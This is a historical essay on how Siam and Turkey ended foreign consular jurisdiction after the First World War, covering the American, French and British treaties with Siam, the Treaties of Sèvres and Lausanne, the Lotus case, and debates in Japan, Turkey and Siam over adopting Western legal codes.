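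The armistice in November eased the dispute somewhat. The French foreign ministry, which wanted good relations with Indochina's neighbour, then arranged for the motor corps to join the occupation of Germany. Vajiravudh called the day his troops crossed the border the proudest of his life. They stayed in the Palatinate until July 1919 and marched in the victory parades in Paris, London and Brussels. Nineteen men died, about half from influenza and the rest in accidents. A rise in silver prices, economic mismanagement and a disastrous rice harvest were the main causes of Siam's postwar financial crisis, which had little to do with the expedition.

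### Charoon in Paris, Kahn in Bangkok

In late 1918 the French government told Gaston Kahn, its minister in Bangkok, to negotiate a treaty like Britain's of 1909. Eldon James, the new American Adviser in Foreign Affairs, told Devawongse that gaining jurisdiction over 225 Frenchmen mattered little compared with getting other states to recognise Siam as fully autonomous and as a member of the family of nations. James wanted nothing less than full control of the tariff. France wanted its citizens to be able to live and own property anywhere in Siam, and if Siam gave them these rights in return for jurisdiction alone, it would have little left to offer for the tariff.

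Kahn's first draft, in January 1919, put all French citizens under the ordinary Siamese courts at once. James approved. Devawongse consulted Prince Charoon, who was about to lead the Siamese delegation at the Paris Peace Conference. Charoon objected that foreign legal advisers would continue to sit in those courts indefinitely, whereas Britain would withdraw its advisers once the Siamese codes were complete. James pointed out that Charoon had misread the British treaty, which set no end date for advisers in the ordinary courts. Charoon admitted his mistake but said he wanted to end all foreign interference in Siamese courts.

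On 22 February Charoon gave the British delegation a memorandum and a draft treaty, and also sent the draft to the French and Americans. James and Devawongse had doubts about his approach but were too late to stop him. In early March Kahn, who had just heard about the draft, came to James's office in a fury, and James had to say he knew nothing about it. Devawongse assured Kahn that it resembled the treaty they were discussing in Bangkok, but it left out the legal advisers. When Kahn saw the text, he suspended the talks and left for Paris.

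Charoon argued in his memorandum that Siam had accepted consular courts when its laws were very different from Europe's, and that its reforms had removed the reason for them. Suthiwartnarueput's *From Extraterritoriality to Equality* gives the figures the delegation used to support its case. British subjects were involved in 1,947 cases in the international courts between 1909 and 1919, and the Appeal Court upheld a British consul's objection in only six. No British consul had removed a case to his own court since 1909. The delegates also said that Siam had joined the war before anyone knew who would win, and that as an agricultural country it did not want a protective tariff.

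In March Charoon wrote home that Siam was "the only country at the Peace Conference that has asked for nothing". He presumably meant that it had asked for no territory or money, since a month earlier he had asked for full Siamese control of courts and customs. None of the three powers would negotiate about such control at the conference.

A British delegate told the Siamese that they would get tariff autonomy, then asked for exclusive oil-prospecting rights for British companies. The delegation sent a member to London to see Lord Curzon, who was running the Foreign Office, but Curzon was too busy. The envoy reported that Siam was "quite out of the minds" of the English. In October 1919 the Foreign Office refused to discuss jurisdiction, saying that Britain had already conceded more than any other power. It was not planning a new commercial treaty either.

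The French were friendly in Paris but put off any talks. In December Kahn told Charoon that France would not give up its tariff rights until Britain or the United States did. He then offered a new protocol on jurisdiction, which was worse than the one he had been negotiating in Bangkok and would have put two foreign judges on Siam's supreme court. Devawongse later blamed Charoon for all of it. He had some reason to be angry, but if James was right about the 225 Frenchmen, the lost treaty was not worth much.

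Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, said that treaty revision had nothing to do with the peace and sent the draft to Washington. Wilson was more encouraging when he met the delegation on 16 May. He said he understood its position and suggested that the League of Nations could consider the question if necessary. Charoon advised his government to send someone to Washington who could make a "social splash", with unlimited money for entertaining.

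Siam got one immediate result from the conference, at Germany's expense. Article 135 of the Treaty of Versailles ended all of Germany's treaties with Siam, and its consular jurisdiction there, as from 22 July 1917. The peace treaties with Austria and Hungary did the same for those countries. A German in Bangkok now went before an ordinary Siamese court, with no European adviser beside the judge and no consul who could intervene, while Siam's allies kept these privileges for their own nationals.

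### The American treaty

In September 1919 Charoon, James and the Siamese ministers posted abroad met in Paris to decide what they would accept. They were prepared to give the powers some guarantees, but they wanted these to be temporary.

The American offer of December 1919 did not meet this condition. It moved Americans to Siamese courts but let their consul remove a case from any Siamese court and try it himself, a power called evocation. The United States would consider ending this power only five years after the Siamese codes came into force. The Siamese said they could accept evocation for as long as twenty years if it then ended automatically. They also objected to evocation from the supreme court, which Siamese law treated as the court of the king in person, because a foreign consul could then override the king.

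In February 1920 the acting secretary of state, Frank Polk, took the dispute to Wilson. The president replied that he had met the Siamese representatives at the peace conference and felt there was "a great deal of force in their contentions". The State Department then conceded both points.

Devawongse still disliked the draft treaty with the United States. Britain could remove cases only from the international courts, and its power to do so shrank as Siam issued each code. The American power also covered the ordinary courts and would last five years longer. Devawongse feared that Britain would refuse to negotiate after seeing the draft. James and Charoon persuaded him to accept it, and Siam and the United States signed the treaty on 16 December 1920.

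The United States also recognised Siam's right to set its own tariff, but Siam could raise duties on American goods only when every other treaty power had agreed to higher duties without asking for anything in return. Like the American tariff agreement with Japan in 1878, this had no immediate effect. But it made it harder for a European power to demand a concession, because any concession would break the American condition.

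Japan signed a similar treaty in March 1924. It had obtained consular jurisdiction in Siam in 1898, a year before the foreign consular courts in Japan closed. That jurisdiction was due to end when the Siamese legal codes were complete. The 1924 treaty moved Japanese subjects to Siamese courts but allowed Japan to remove their cases from those courts until five years after the codes were complete.

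### Francis Sayre in Europe

Britain and France did not follow the American example for more than four years. According to Numnonda's *The American Foreign Affairs Advisers in Thailand, 1917-1940*, Siam blamed the delay partly on the European diplomats in Bangkok, who were reluctant to give up local privileges. In 1924 the king therefore sent James's successor, Francis Sayre, to visit the European foreign ministries one by one. Sayre was a Harvard law professor and Wilson's son-in-law.

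France had agreed in 1923 to negotiate on the basis of the American treaty. Its list of wishes included more French legal advisers, French members of the commission drafting the codes and French lessons in Siamese schools. France said these were not compensation, which the American treaty did not allow, and Siam granted them. Sayre reached Paris in December 1924 and settled the remaining points with Fernand Pila, the French minister to Siam, who was on leave and sympathetic. Just before the signing, a drunken Siamese man assaulted a French citizen in Siam. France suspected that the motive was hatred of foreigners and delayed signing until the king sent a message of regret. The two sides signed the treaty on 14 February 1925.

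Ten days later Sayre met Austen Chamberlain, the British foreign secretary. Chamberlain offered to let import duties rise from 3 to 5 per cent but would not grant tariff autonomy. He wanted to leave jurisdiction as it was until five years after the codes were complete, and then reconsider. He pointed out that Britain had far more trade at stake in Siam than the United States did.

Sayre replied that the American terms would protect British merchants better than Britain's own treaty, because they would give British consuls a wider and longer-lasting power to remove cases, the same power that had worried Devawongse in 1920. Britain insisted on European legal advisers in the courts, but Siam did not plan to dismiss them, so in practice Britain would have both safeguards. On tariffs, Sayre said that Siamese farmers needed cheap imports, and he offered a separate commercial treaty to limit duties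 on the main British goods for a fixed period.

Chamberlain found this reasonable and asked Sayre to put it to the other departments. Robert Greg, the British minister in Bangkok, sent a long list of objections in June, and Sayre hurried back from The Hague to argue most of them away. Britain signed on 14 July 1925. Foreign Office officials told Sayre that they were surprised, since they had planned to make no concessions on courts or tariffs until the codes were finished.

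| | United States, 1920 | France, 1925 | Britain, 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts for its nationals | Ordinary Siamese courts | International courts for French citizens until the codes were in force, then ordinary courts | Ordinary Siamese courts |
| Consul's power to remove cases | Until five years after the codes | For French citizens, until five years after the codes | Until five years after the codes |
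| Foreign judges or advisers | None required | European judges on appeals until the codes were in force | None required by treaty, but Siam promised to keep some advisers |
| Higher tariffs | Once all the other powers agreed without compensation | Same condition | Same condition, with a 5 per cent limit on some British goods for ten years |

Many of France's Asian subjects were already under ordinary Siamese courts. The others would join them once the codes were in force, with no right of removal after that. The British protocol, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the United Kingdom and Siam* (1926), allowed consuls to remove cases for five years after the codes took effect "but no longer". James had demanded a similar definite limit from the Americans in 1920.

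By July 1926 the Netherlands, Spain, Portugal, Denmark, Sweden, Italy, Belgium and Norway had signed too. Sayre's article *The Passing of Extraterritoriality in Siam* (1928) dates the last ratification, Belgium's, to 25 March 1927. All the powers had agreed, and Siam introduced its new tariff that month.

### The codes and the last treaties

The consuls could still remove cases, and they would keep this power until five years after Siam finished its codes. Siam issued the civil and commercial code in parts, ending with the books on the family and inheritance. These came into force on 1 October 1935, together with new codes of civil and criminal procedure, and the international courts closed the same day. Under the existing treaties, the consuls' power would end on 1 October 1940.

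A coup in 1932 ended the absolute monarchy, and the new leaders wanted treaties without unequal terms. The treaties of the 1920s allowed either side to withdraw after ten years. On 5 November 1936 Siam gave all the treaty powers a year's notice of withdrawal, sent them drafts of new treaties and asked them to give up what it called the "theoretical and unused right of evocation".

By this stage the hardest question with the United States was land ownership. Americans wanted the same right to own land as the Siamese. The Siamese government feared that if it agreed, Japan would claim the same right and settle farmers in Siam. In the end Siam gave land rights only to Americans from states that gave the same rights to Siamese.

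Britain surrendered its power to remove cases on 23 November 1937, on condition that the Siamese government submit a bill to the National Assembly within a year, setting out which country's law would apply in cases involving foreigners. The other powers followed, though Japan and the United States did not complete the step until 1938. France promised not to use its power after signing in December 1937, but it was the last to exchange ratifications, on 27 January 1939. Suthiwartnarueput dates the end of extraterritoriality in Siam to that day, while other historians put it in 1937 or 1938.

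### How much the war bought

By joining the war, Siam gained a seat at the peace conference, a signature on the Treaty of Versailles and the end of German and Austro-Hungarian privileges in the country. These gains came quickly and with little sacrifice. Siam also became a founding member of the League of Nations, but it might have done so without fighting. Persia stayed neutral, and the conference refused to hear its delegation, yet it still joined the League as an original member.

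The treaties with the Allies are harder to attribute to the war. Oblas thinks sympathy for Siam's war effort played some part, but "by no means" the most important one. The United States had been ready to negotiate since 1916, and its entry into the war interrupted the talks. Britain and France made their concessions more than seven years after Siam declared war. Far Outliers, by contrast, calls Siam's intervention the most successful of those made in 1917 in relation to its aims. But that judgement depends on treating the treaties of 1920 and 1925 as results of the war, which is disputed.

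Wilson's reply to Polk is the best evidence of a connection between Siam's entry into the war and its new treaties. Wilson cited his meeting with the Siamese in Paris, and the State Department then accepted a fixed end to American privileges. He would probably not have met them if Siam had stayed neutral. Sayre later used the American terms as the model for his treaties in Europe. The war therefore probably helped Siam get a better American treaty and, through it, the later ones, but ending foreign privileges completely took years of further bargaining and a full set of legal codes.

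China declared war on Germany in August 1917, three weeks after Siam, and well over 100,000 Chinese labourers worked for the Allies in France. China also had a seat at the Paris peace conference and asked for an end to consular jurisdiction, but the conference declined to consider the request. China refused to sign the Treaty of Versailles because the treaty gave Germany's rights in Shandong to Japan, but it joined the League through the treaty with Austria. Germany gave up its consular courts in China in 1921, but Britain and the United States kept theirs until 1943.

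China and Siam both got a conference seat, League membership and the end of German privileges, but only Siam persuaded its allies to give up their courts in the 1920s. Siam probably succeeded for reasons unrelated to the war. France and Britain had already put many of their subjects under Siamese courts in 1907 and 1909, and Siam had a single government that could promise legal codes and enforce them, while rival armies were fighting over China. The powers also had much less to lose in Siam. Only 155 Americans lived there in 1909, and one of the United States' reasons for refusing to put them under Siamese courts had been that China would ask for the same.

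## Turkey from the abrogation of 1914 to the Treaty of Lausanne

On 9 September 1914 the Ottoman government informed the foreign embassies in Constantinople that the capitulations would end on 1 October. Ottoman ministers had been asking the powers to agree to this since 1856, but now the government acted without asking. Newspapers from Istanbul to Baghdad celebrated "independence" and the end of "slavery" (Genell 2026, *From Law to Force*).

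The Committee of Union and Progress, the party of the Young Turks, controlled this government. In 1908 it had forced the sultan to restore the constitution he had suspended thirty years earlier. In 1913 the grand vizier sent Cavid Bey, the party's financial expert, to Paris to negotiate an end to the capitulations, but he came back with nothing.

### Why September 1914

On 2 August 1914 the Ottomans signed a secret alliance with Germany but stayed out of the fighting. Four days later two German warships, the *Goeben* and the *Breslau*, were fleeing the British navy towards the Straits, the passage between the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. *Amerikan Diplomatik Belgelerine Göre Osmanlı Devleti’nin Kapitülasyonları Kaldırması* (Ak, 2026) describes the conditions that the grand vizier, Said Halim Pasha, set for letting them in. One was German support for abolishing the capitulations, and the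 German ambassador agreed.

Britain, France and Russia wanted the Ottoman Empire to stay neutral. According to a message from Berlin, printed in an American paper under the headline *Three Entente Powers and Turkey* and reproduced by Utah Digital Newspapers, they offered to give up the capitulations in return, and the Ottomans answered that their neutrality was not for sale. This account was probably an exaggeration that suited Germany. According to Ak, the three ambassadors refused to give up their courts under existing conditions and would discuss only the financial privileges.

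*The Attempt of Turkey to Abrogate the Capitulations*, a 1914 editorial in the *American Journal of International Law*, argued that the Ottomans expected both alliances to accept the abrogation in return for Ottoman neutrality. It also noted a precedent in Russia's rejection of the Black Sea clauses in 1870, which the powers eventually accepted.

Germany still protested the abrogation alongside France, whose army it was fighting on the Marne. It said that one party could not cancel a treaty alone. Germany also had subjects and businesses in the empire, and it presumably resented making this concession to an ally that had not yet started fighting. The American reply, *The Secretary of State to the Turkish Ambassador* (1914), denied that the Ottoman government had any right to set aside the capitulations.

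The Ottomans held that the sultans had granted the privileges freely and could take them back. They told the powers that they meant no hostility and were ready to make commercial treaties, as the New Zealand newspaper the *Colonist* reported in *Attitude of Turkey* (1914). The American editorial objected that reform should come before renunciation, as it had in Japan. Without such reforms, the United States had given up its courts only where a "civilized" country had taken over, as France had in Tunis and Madagascar.

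None of the protesting powers used force. Germany needed the Ottomans to enter the war, and its enemies hoped to keep them out. At the end of October Ottoman ships attacked Russian ports, and the empire joined the war on Germany's side.

### New rules for foreigners

Henry Morgenthau, the American ambassador, reported in a telegram, *The Ambassador in Turkey (Morgenthau) to the Secretary of State* (1914), that the first day without capitulations passed quietly. The government closed the foreign post offices and raised customs duties. Officials in Aleppo threatened to arrest an American for an offence committed in April, but the minister of justice promised to stop them. In the afternoon the minister of war went with Morgenthau to Robert College, an American school, to arrange a class for his brother. Morgenthau thought this would reassure Americans.

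The government had cancelled the old rules before writing new ones. On 16 October Morgenthau reported that it was only now deciding how to treat foreigners, and that for the time being nobody could arrest a foreigner without consulting two ministers. An official commission had advised leaving some cases with the consular courts until Ottoman law had a procedure like Europe's, so it seems to have accepted part of the foreigners' case. The British Chamber of Commerce in Constantinople reported this advice in September, in a text reprinted in *The Capitulations*, a memorandum by British residents held by the Qatar Digital Library.

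Marriage and divorce were the largest gap in state law, since the Mecelle had left them to the religious courts of each community. In October 1917 the government issued a family law with separate rules for Muslims, Christians and Jews. *A Prolonged Abrogation?* (Dannies and Hock, 2020) argues that this law was a critical step in ending the capitulations because it brought the last large area of private law under the state, whereas historians usually treat it as a reform of women's rights. The Greek Orthodox patriarchate and the ambassador of Austria-Hungary, an ally, both objected to the law. Germany had by then signed new legal treaties to replace its old privileges.

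The war also removed foreign restraints on how the government treated its own subjects. From 1915 the government deported the Armenians of Anatolia, and massacre, hunger and disease killed between about 600,000 and 1.5 million of them. In May 1915 Britain, France and Russia condemned the killings as crimes "against humanity and civilization" and promised to hold Ottoman ministers responsible.

### The Treaty of Sèvres

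The empire signed an armistice on 30 October 1918, and Allied forces moved into Constantinople, where they brought back mixed courts and foreign privileges. In June 1919 the sultan's government repealed the family law. On 10 August 1920 it signed the *Treaty of Peace with Turkey* (1920) at Sèvres, near Paris.

The treaty detached the Arab provinces and gave eastern Thrace to Greece. It recognised an independent Armenia, whose border the American president would draw. The Kurdish areas would get self-government and could ask the League of Nations for independence within a year. Greece would govern Smyrna (now Izmir), the main port on the Aegean. The sultan kept formal sovereignty there, represented by a Turkish flag on one outer fort. After five years a local parliament could ask to join Greece.

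What remained of the empire would have had little control over its own money. The financial clauses, which the Qatar Digital Library reproduces, provided for a commission of one British, one French and one Italian member, with a Turk to advise them. The government would have had to show the commission its budget before parliament saw it, and parliament could not have changed it without the commission's approval. The government would also have needed the commission's consent for any loan and, under Article 239, for any new concession, even to a Turk.

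Article 261 restored the capitulations to the Allied powers that had held them before the war and extended them to those that had not, including Japan. Japan had never had a treaty with the Ottomans, because they had refused to grant it the same privileges as the Europeans. It would now have the right to open consular courts in Turkey, twenty-one years after the last such courts had closed on its own soil. Britain, France, Italy and Japan would also each appoint a member to a commission that would design a new judicial system for Turkey. The commission had to consult the Turkish government, but Turkey agreed in advance to accept whatever scheme the four powers approved.

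### The war that undid it

No Ottoman parliament ratified the Treaty of Sèvres. By the time the sultan's delegates signed it, a rival government at Ankara, led by Mustafa Kemal, controlled much of Anatolia. Kemal, an Ottoman general, had begun to organise resistance in May 1919, days after Greek troops landed at Smyrna with Allied support. His forces defeated Armenia in late 1920. In March 1921 Soviet Russia signed a treaty with Ankara that declared the capitulations void, and in October France made an agreement with Ankara and withdrew from southern Anatolia.

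The Greek army advanced to within about 80 kilometres of Ankara before the Turks stopped it on the Sakarya river in September 1921. A year later the Turks broke the Greek front and, on 9 September 1922, entered Smyrna. Within days a fire destroyed the city's Greek and Armenian quarters and killed many thousands of people. The Turkish army then advanced towards the Straits, where British troops held the Asian shore at Chanak. France and Italy withdrew their men. Britain came close to war, but on 11 October both sides accepted an armistice.

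A week before the armistice, the British, French and Italian chambers of commerce in Constantinople asked their governments to keep the old protection. In a text printed with the British residents' memorandum, they suggested that if Turkish pride required the Allies to declare the capitulations abolished, the Allies should restore the same rights "under another form". The French chamber complained that France and Italy had lost all influence by saying so openly that they would never fight the Turks.

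### The negotiation at Lausanne

The peace conference opened at Lausanne in Switzerland on 20 November 1922. The Ankara government had abolished the sultanate on 1 November, so it alone represented Turkey. Its chief delegate, İsmet Pasha, was a general who had commanded forces against the Greeks. Lord Curzon, now the British foreign secretary, dominated the Allied side.

The Allies were ready to give up the word "capitulations" but wanted safeguards for foreigners. They first asked for foreign judges in cases involving foreigners. When İsmet refused, they asked for legal advisers whose consent Turkish officials would need before arresting a foreigner or searching his house. İsmet answered that no independent state accepted such terms and Turkey would not either. He was hard of hearing and often had to wait for instructions from Ankara, which slowed the talks and wore down the other delegates.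 Joseph Grew, an American observer, recorded Curzon comparing him to a music box that played the same tune, "sovereignty", every day.

At the end of January 1923 Curzon gave the Turks a complete draft treaty and announced that he was leaving. On 4 February İsmet accepted most of the territorial terms but refused those on the courts and the economy, and Curzon took the train home that evening. Fighting did not resume. The Allies had no army ready to make Turkey sign, and the Turks did not want to attack the British. The talks began again in April with Sir Horace Rumbold in Curzon's place, and the delegates signed the treaty on 24 July 1923.

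In Article 28 of the *Treaty of Peace with Turkey Signed at Lausanne* (Legislationline, 1923), each signatory accepted "the complete abolition of the Capitulations in Turkey in every respect". The preamble based future relations on "respect for the independence and sovereignty of States", whereas in 1856 the Ottomans had received only a share in the "advantages" of European public law.

The safeguard for foreigners was in a separate declaration, which the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes. In it, Turkey first insisted that its courts could already protect foreigners "without any kind of foreign interference", then offered to employ European legal counsellors for at least five years. It would choose them from a list drawn up by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League's new court at The Hague, and only from countries that had been neutral in the war. They would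 be Turkish officials under the minister of justice, posted in Constantinople and Smyrna. They could watch trials, receive complaints and write reports, and they would help draft new laws. Officials in those two districts had to tell them of arrests and house searches, but only afterwards.

These terms were much lighter than those Siam was still under in 1923, because the counsellors in Turkey could not decide cases. Turkey also agreed that, for seven years, non-Muslim foreigners would have their marriages, divorces and similar matters handled by courts in their home countries. This kept such cases away from Turkish religious law without letting consuls judge them in Turkey. İsmet and Rumbold exchanged further letters on the treatment of British schools, hospitals and charities, which are included in a British print of the agreements held by the Institut kurde.

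| | Sèvres, 1920 | Lausanne, 1923 |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulations | Restored, and extended to new Allied powers | Abolished |
| Courts | Consular courts until four powers had approved a new system | Turkish courts, with European counsellors as observers |
| Import duties | The rates of 1907 (11 per cent), which only the foreign commission could change | The Ottoman tariff of 1916, adjusted for inflation, for five years |
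| Budget and loans | Under the foreign commission | Under Turkish control, though Turkey took over part of the Ottoman debt |
| Straits | An international commission with its own flag, budget and police, on which Turkey would get one vote after joining the League | Demilitarized shores, and a weaker commission with a Turkish chairman |
| Army | 50,000 men and a bodyguard of 700, all volunteers | No general limit |
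| Smyrna | Greek administration | Turkish |
| Eastern Anatolia | Part to Armenia, and self-government for the Kurds | Turkish |
| Greeks in Turkey, Muslims in Greece | Voluntary emigration | Compulsory exchange, with exceptions |
| Wartime massacres | Return of property, and trials of suspects | Amnesty |

The limits on Turkish sovereignty were temporary. Turkey regained control of its tariffs in 1929. In 1936 it won the right to put troops and guns back on the Straits, this time with the consent of most of the other signatories, at a conference in Montreux. Turkey did not recover the Arab provinces, which Ankara had not seriously tried to regain.

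### The people who lost their homes

On 30 January 1923, days before Curzon left, Greece and Turkey agreed to exchange populations. The exchange was compulsory, whereas the Treaty of Sèvres had provided for "reciprocal and voluntary" emigration between the two countries. It covered Turkish citizens of the Greek Orthodox religion and Greek citizens of the Muslim religion, whatever language they spoke. Orthodox families from central Anatolia who knew only Turkish had to go to Greece, and Greek-speaking Muslims from Crete had to go to Turkey. None of them could return without the permission of the government that had expelled them.

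About 1.2 million Christians and nearly 400,000 Muslims lost their homes in this way. Most of the Christians had already fled, many from Smyrna, and the convention made their exile permanent. According to Wikipedia's *Treaty of Lausanne*, the exchange exempted about 270,000 Greek Orthodox in Constantinople and on two islands, and about 129,000 Muslims in Western Thrace. Curzon called the exchange "a thoroughly bad and vicious solution", but accepted it. The Norwegian explorer Fridtjof Nansen, who had proposed it on behalf of the League, thought leaving the refugees in limbo would be worse.

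The Armenians got less than the Greeks. The Treaty of Sèvres had annulled the 1915 law under which the Ottoman state took over Armenian property, and had promised to help survivors return home. The Treaty of Lausanne did not mention the Armenians by name, and few could return.

For decades the powers had cited the treatment of Ottoman Christians as a reason to intervene in the empire and keep their courts there. Before the war roughly one person in five in what is now Turkey was not a Muslim, but the census of 1927 counted fewer than one in thirty. Turkey promised at Lausanne to protect its remaining minorities, under the League's guarantee, but they were now too few to give the powers much reason to intervene. Massacre and expulsion had removed one of the main obstacles to recognition, and the peace treaty ratified much of the resulting change in population.

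### Law or force

Genell argues that with the abrogation of 1914, Ottoman policy shifted profoundly from relying on law and negotiation to relying on power. Events after 1914 largely support this. Foreign privileges returned when the Ottoman army lost in 1918 and disappeared again after the Turkish army won in 1922. Turkish courts and codes changed little between Sèvres and Lausanne, so legal reform cannot explain why the Allies offered such different terms.

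The Ottomans still used legal argument in 1914. They declared in their note that "the general principles of international law" would now govern their relations with the powers, as they had asked since 1856. After its victory, the Ankara government could have shut every consular court and ignored the protests, as the Ottomans had in 1914. But force alone could not get it the other governments' signatures, so it negotiated for eight months and accepted counsellors and a fixed tariff.

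Winrow (2020) argues in *Reconstituting sovereignty* that the signatures mattered because sovereignty depends on other states accepting the claim to it. He also argues that the Young Turks and their successors kept reshaping their state to fit changing ideas of what a legitimate state was, the last of which was the nation-state. This helps to explain what Ankara wanted from the conference, but the Allies had heard similar claims from the sultan's government in 1919 and had answered with the Treaty of Sèvres.

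### The codes of 1926 and the *Lotus*

Turkey became a republic in October 1923 and closed its Islamic courts the next year. In February 1926 parliament adopted a civil code translated, with some changes, from the Swiss one. The code, which took effect that October, ended polygamy and made civil marriage compulsory. The government also brought in a penal code based on Italy's. The minister of justice, Mahmut Esat, had studied law at Fribourg in Switzerland. Dannies and Hock note that he wrote his doctoral thesis there on the capitulations.

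In Japan and Siam, the powers had agreed to give up their judicial privileges only once the legal codes were finished. In Turkey, they gave them up more than two years before the country adopted its civil code. The promise at Lausanne to study reforms may have encouraged the government, and the European counsellors helped draft laws. But the Allies could no longer reopen their courts if the code disappointed them. Mustafa Kemal wanted a secular society and had domestic reasons for replacing Islamic family law.

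A shipping accident soon tested the new courts. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish collier, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turks died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch. A Turkish court convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. The Turkish captain received a slightly heavier sentence.

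Before 1914 a French consul would have claimed jurisdiction over Demons, a French officer. France now protested that only French courts could try him for something he had done on a French ship at sea. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which had been assigned to list counsellors for Turkey. Mahmut Esat argued the Turkish case himself.

The Lausanne agreements required questions of jurisdiction to be decided under the principles of international law. France argued that Turkey therefore needed a rule allowing it to try Demons. Turkey replied that it could try him unless a rule forbade it. France also pointed out that the Allies at Lausanne had rejected a Turkish proposal to extend its jurisdiction to crimes committed abroad. The court refused to consider the drafting history because it found the text clear enough.

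On 7 September 1927 the judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The majority held that "restrictions upon the independence of States" cannot be presumed. Since the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, the court treated the offence as committed on Turkish territory, and it found no rule that gave France sole jurisdiction. States later changed the law on collisions by treaty, largely as France had wanted. When Turkey made surnames compulsory in 1934, Mahmut Esat took the name Bozkurt, after the collier.

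## Whether states that adopted Western forms remained themselves

By the end of 1935, courts in Japan, Siam and Turkey were all applying civil codes based largely on European models. The Japanese journalist Kuga Katsunan had warned in the late 1880s that a country that lost its own character to another's culture would lose the basis of its independence. If he was right, a government might win recognition only by giving up what it had wanted to protect.

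Many reformers did not accept that they had to choose between adopting Western forms and remaining themselves. Some thought civilization was a stage any people could reach, so it belonged to no particular people. Others wanted to borrow Europe's techniques and keep their own morals.

### Dancing for treaty revision

Fukuzawa Yukichi belonged to the first group. In *An Outline of a Theory of Civilization* (1875) he ranked Europe and America highest for the time being, but thought they too had a long way to go. He argued that Japan had to catch up to stay independent. He warned that Western clothes and buildings were easy to acquire, but that a habit of independent inquiry was harder and mattered more.

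Ten years later his newspaper printed an unsigned editorial that historians generally attribute to him. In *Datsu-A Ron*, or "On Leaving Asia" (1885), he compared the spread of Western civilization to measles travelling from Nagasaki to Tokyo. He argued that nobody could stop either, but that civilization did more good than harm. Korean reformers he supported had failed in a coup the previous December, and he now expected Korea and China to lose their independence within a few years. He also worried that Westerners who saw arbitrary government in China or cruel punishments in Korea might assume that Japan was the same. Uemura, a historian of social thought, thinks the editorial greatly influenced Japanese imperialism. That seems doubtful, because few people paid it much attention until after the Second World War.

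Inoue Kaoru tried to improve Japan's reputation by entertaining foreigners. At the Rokumeikan, a pavilion he opened in Tokyo in 1883, ministers and their wives wore European evening dress and danced with diplomats from the countries whose treaties with Japan he wanted revised. The French novelist Pierre Loti went to a ball there, compared the building to a casino in a provincial spa town, and thought the Japanese ladies danced like automata. The French cartoonist Georges Bigot drew a Japanese couple in Western clothes whose reflections in the mirror were monkeys. In April 1887 the prime minister, Ito Hirobumi, gave a fancy-dress ball, and the Japanese press was soon full of scandalous stories about it. According to Samurai Archives' *Fukuzawa Yukichi*, Inoue still argued that year that Japan had to become a European-style empire to keep its independence.

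In 1888 Miyake Setsurei, Shiga Shigetaka and others founded a magazine to defend what they called *kokusui*, the national essence. They did not oppose Western learning. Miyake had studied philosophy at Tokyo University, and Shiga had attended an agricultural college that Americans had helped set up. Shiga wanted Japan to digest Western civilization in a Japanese stomach, so that it became part of a Japanese body. He found the national essence mainly in artistic taste, so the idea gave little guidance for drafting laws.

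The government was more definite about what was Japanese. In 1890 the emperor's Rescript on Education told pupils to be loyal and filial. The civil code of 1898 gave the head of each household power over where its members lived and whom they married. Conservatives defended this as Japanese custom, but the code resembled the family rules of the samurai, a small minority, more than those of most farmers. Many families were therefore adopting unfamiliar rules that were presented to them as tradition.

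### Culture and civilization in Turkey

In *A Genealogy of the Concept of Civilization (Medeniyet) in Ottoman Political Thought*, Palabıyık (2022) finds that the Ottoman diplomat Reşid Pasha used the French word *civilisation* in a dispatch from Paris in 1834, explaining it as the decency of the people and the enforcement of laws. Three years later another diplomat translated it as *medeniyet*, from the Arabic word for "city". The first Ottomans to use the word meant by it a practice that would improve the state. From the 1860s writers argued about how much of civilization they had to take from Europe. Most came to favour adopting European science and technology while keeping Islamic or, later, Turkish morals.

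Law was hard to place on either side of that line. Cevdet Pasha had opposed translating the French civil code because he thought that overturning a nation's fundamental laws amounted to destroying the nation. He also argued that the Mecelle would help the commercial courts by answering, in Turkish, recurring questions about sales and guarantees that their French-based code did not cover. Few of the courts' members could read the Arabic works that did.

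The sociologist Ziya Gökalp, writing mostly in the 1910s and early 1920s, turned the distinction into a theory. He thought that many nations shared a civilization, and that a nation could move from one civilization to another. Culture, which he called by the Arabic word *hars*, belonged to a single nation and consisted of its language, morals and taste. In his view, the Turks could therefore leave the civilization of the East, join that of Europe and remain Turks. The encyclopaedia article *Ziya Gökalp* reports that he admired Japan for modernizing without abandoning its culture.

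Celarent (2012), in *Turkish Nationalism and Western Civilization by Ziya Gökalp*, points out that Gökalp counted religion as part of civilization because many nations shared it, which left language as the core of Turkish identity. Celarent's main objection is that Gökalp thought he was discovering Turkish culture when he was largely inventing it. At the start of the twentieth century, "Turk" still meant little more than "peasant", and many Ottomans spoke several languages and felt no need to choose between them.

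Mustafa Kemal's government kept Gökalp's nationalism but dropped his limit on borrowing. Kemal told a French journalist in 1923 that there were many countries but only one civilization, and that a nation had to join it to progress. In 1926 Mahmut Esat, the minister who brought in the Swiss civil code, wrote that the Turkish nation had to adapt to contemporary civilization and could not expect civilization to adapt to it, which was nearly the opposite of what Cevdet Pasha had believed. The government replaced the fez with the European hat in 1925 and the Arabic script with a Latin one in 1928. *Ziya Gökalp’te Hars kavramı ve bu kavramın sonraki yıllarda Türkiye’de kültür tartışmalarına* finds an especially strong turn to the West after 1930, which reduced the differences that *hars* stood for.

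Opposing the hat law could lead to execution. In 1924, more than a year before the law, the religious scholar İskilipli Atıf had published a pamphlet against hats and the imitation of Europeans. A special tribunal condemned him for inciting resistance to the law, and the government hanged him in February 1926.

### Siwilai and the king's imitation

The Siamese borrowed the English word "civilized" as *siwilai*, which Winichakul (2000), in *The Quest for "Siwilai"*, traces to the middle of the nineteenth century. King Mongkut, Chulalongkorn's father, admitted that Siam was half civilized and half barbarian. The elite wanted to be *siwilai* but disagreed on what it required, and their suggestions ranged from law codes to white teeth. On Chulalongkorn's first trip to Europe, in 1897, he and his party gave up chewing betel and removed the black tooth stains that Siamese people had long thought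 beautiful. But the court defended Buddhism and made excuses for polygamy. Chulalongkorn also rejected calls for a parliament, and when a critic praised Europeans for their political harmony, he replied, with some justification, that they had very little.

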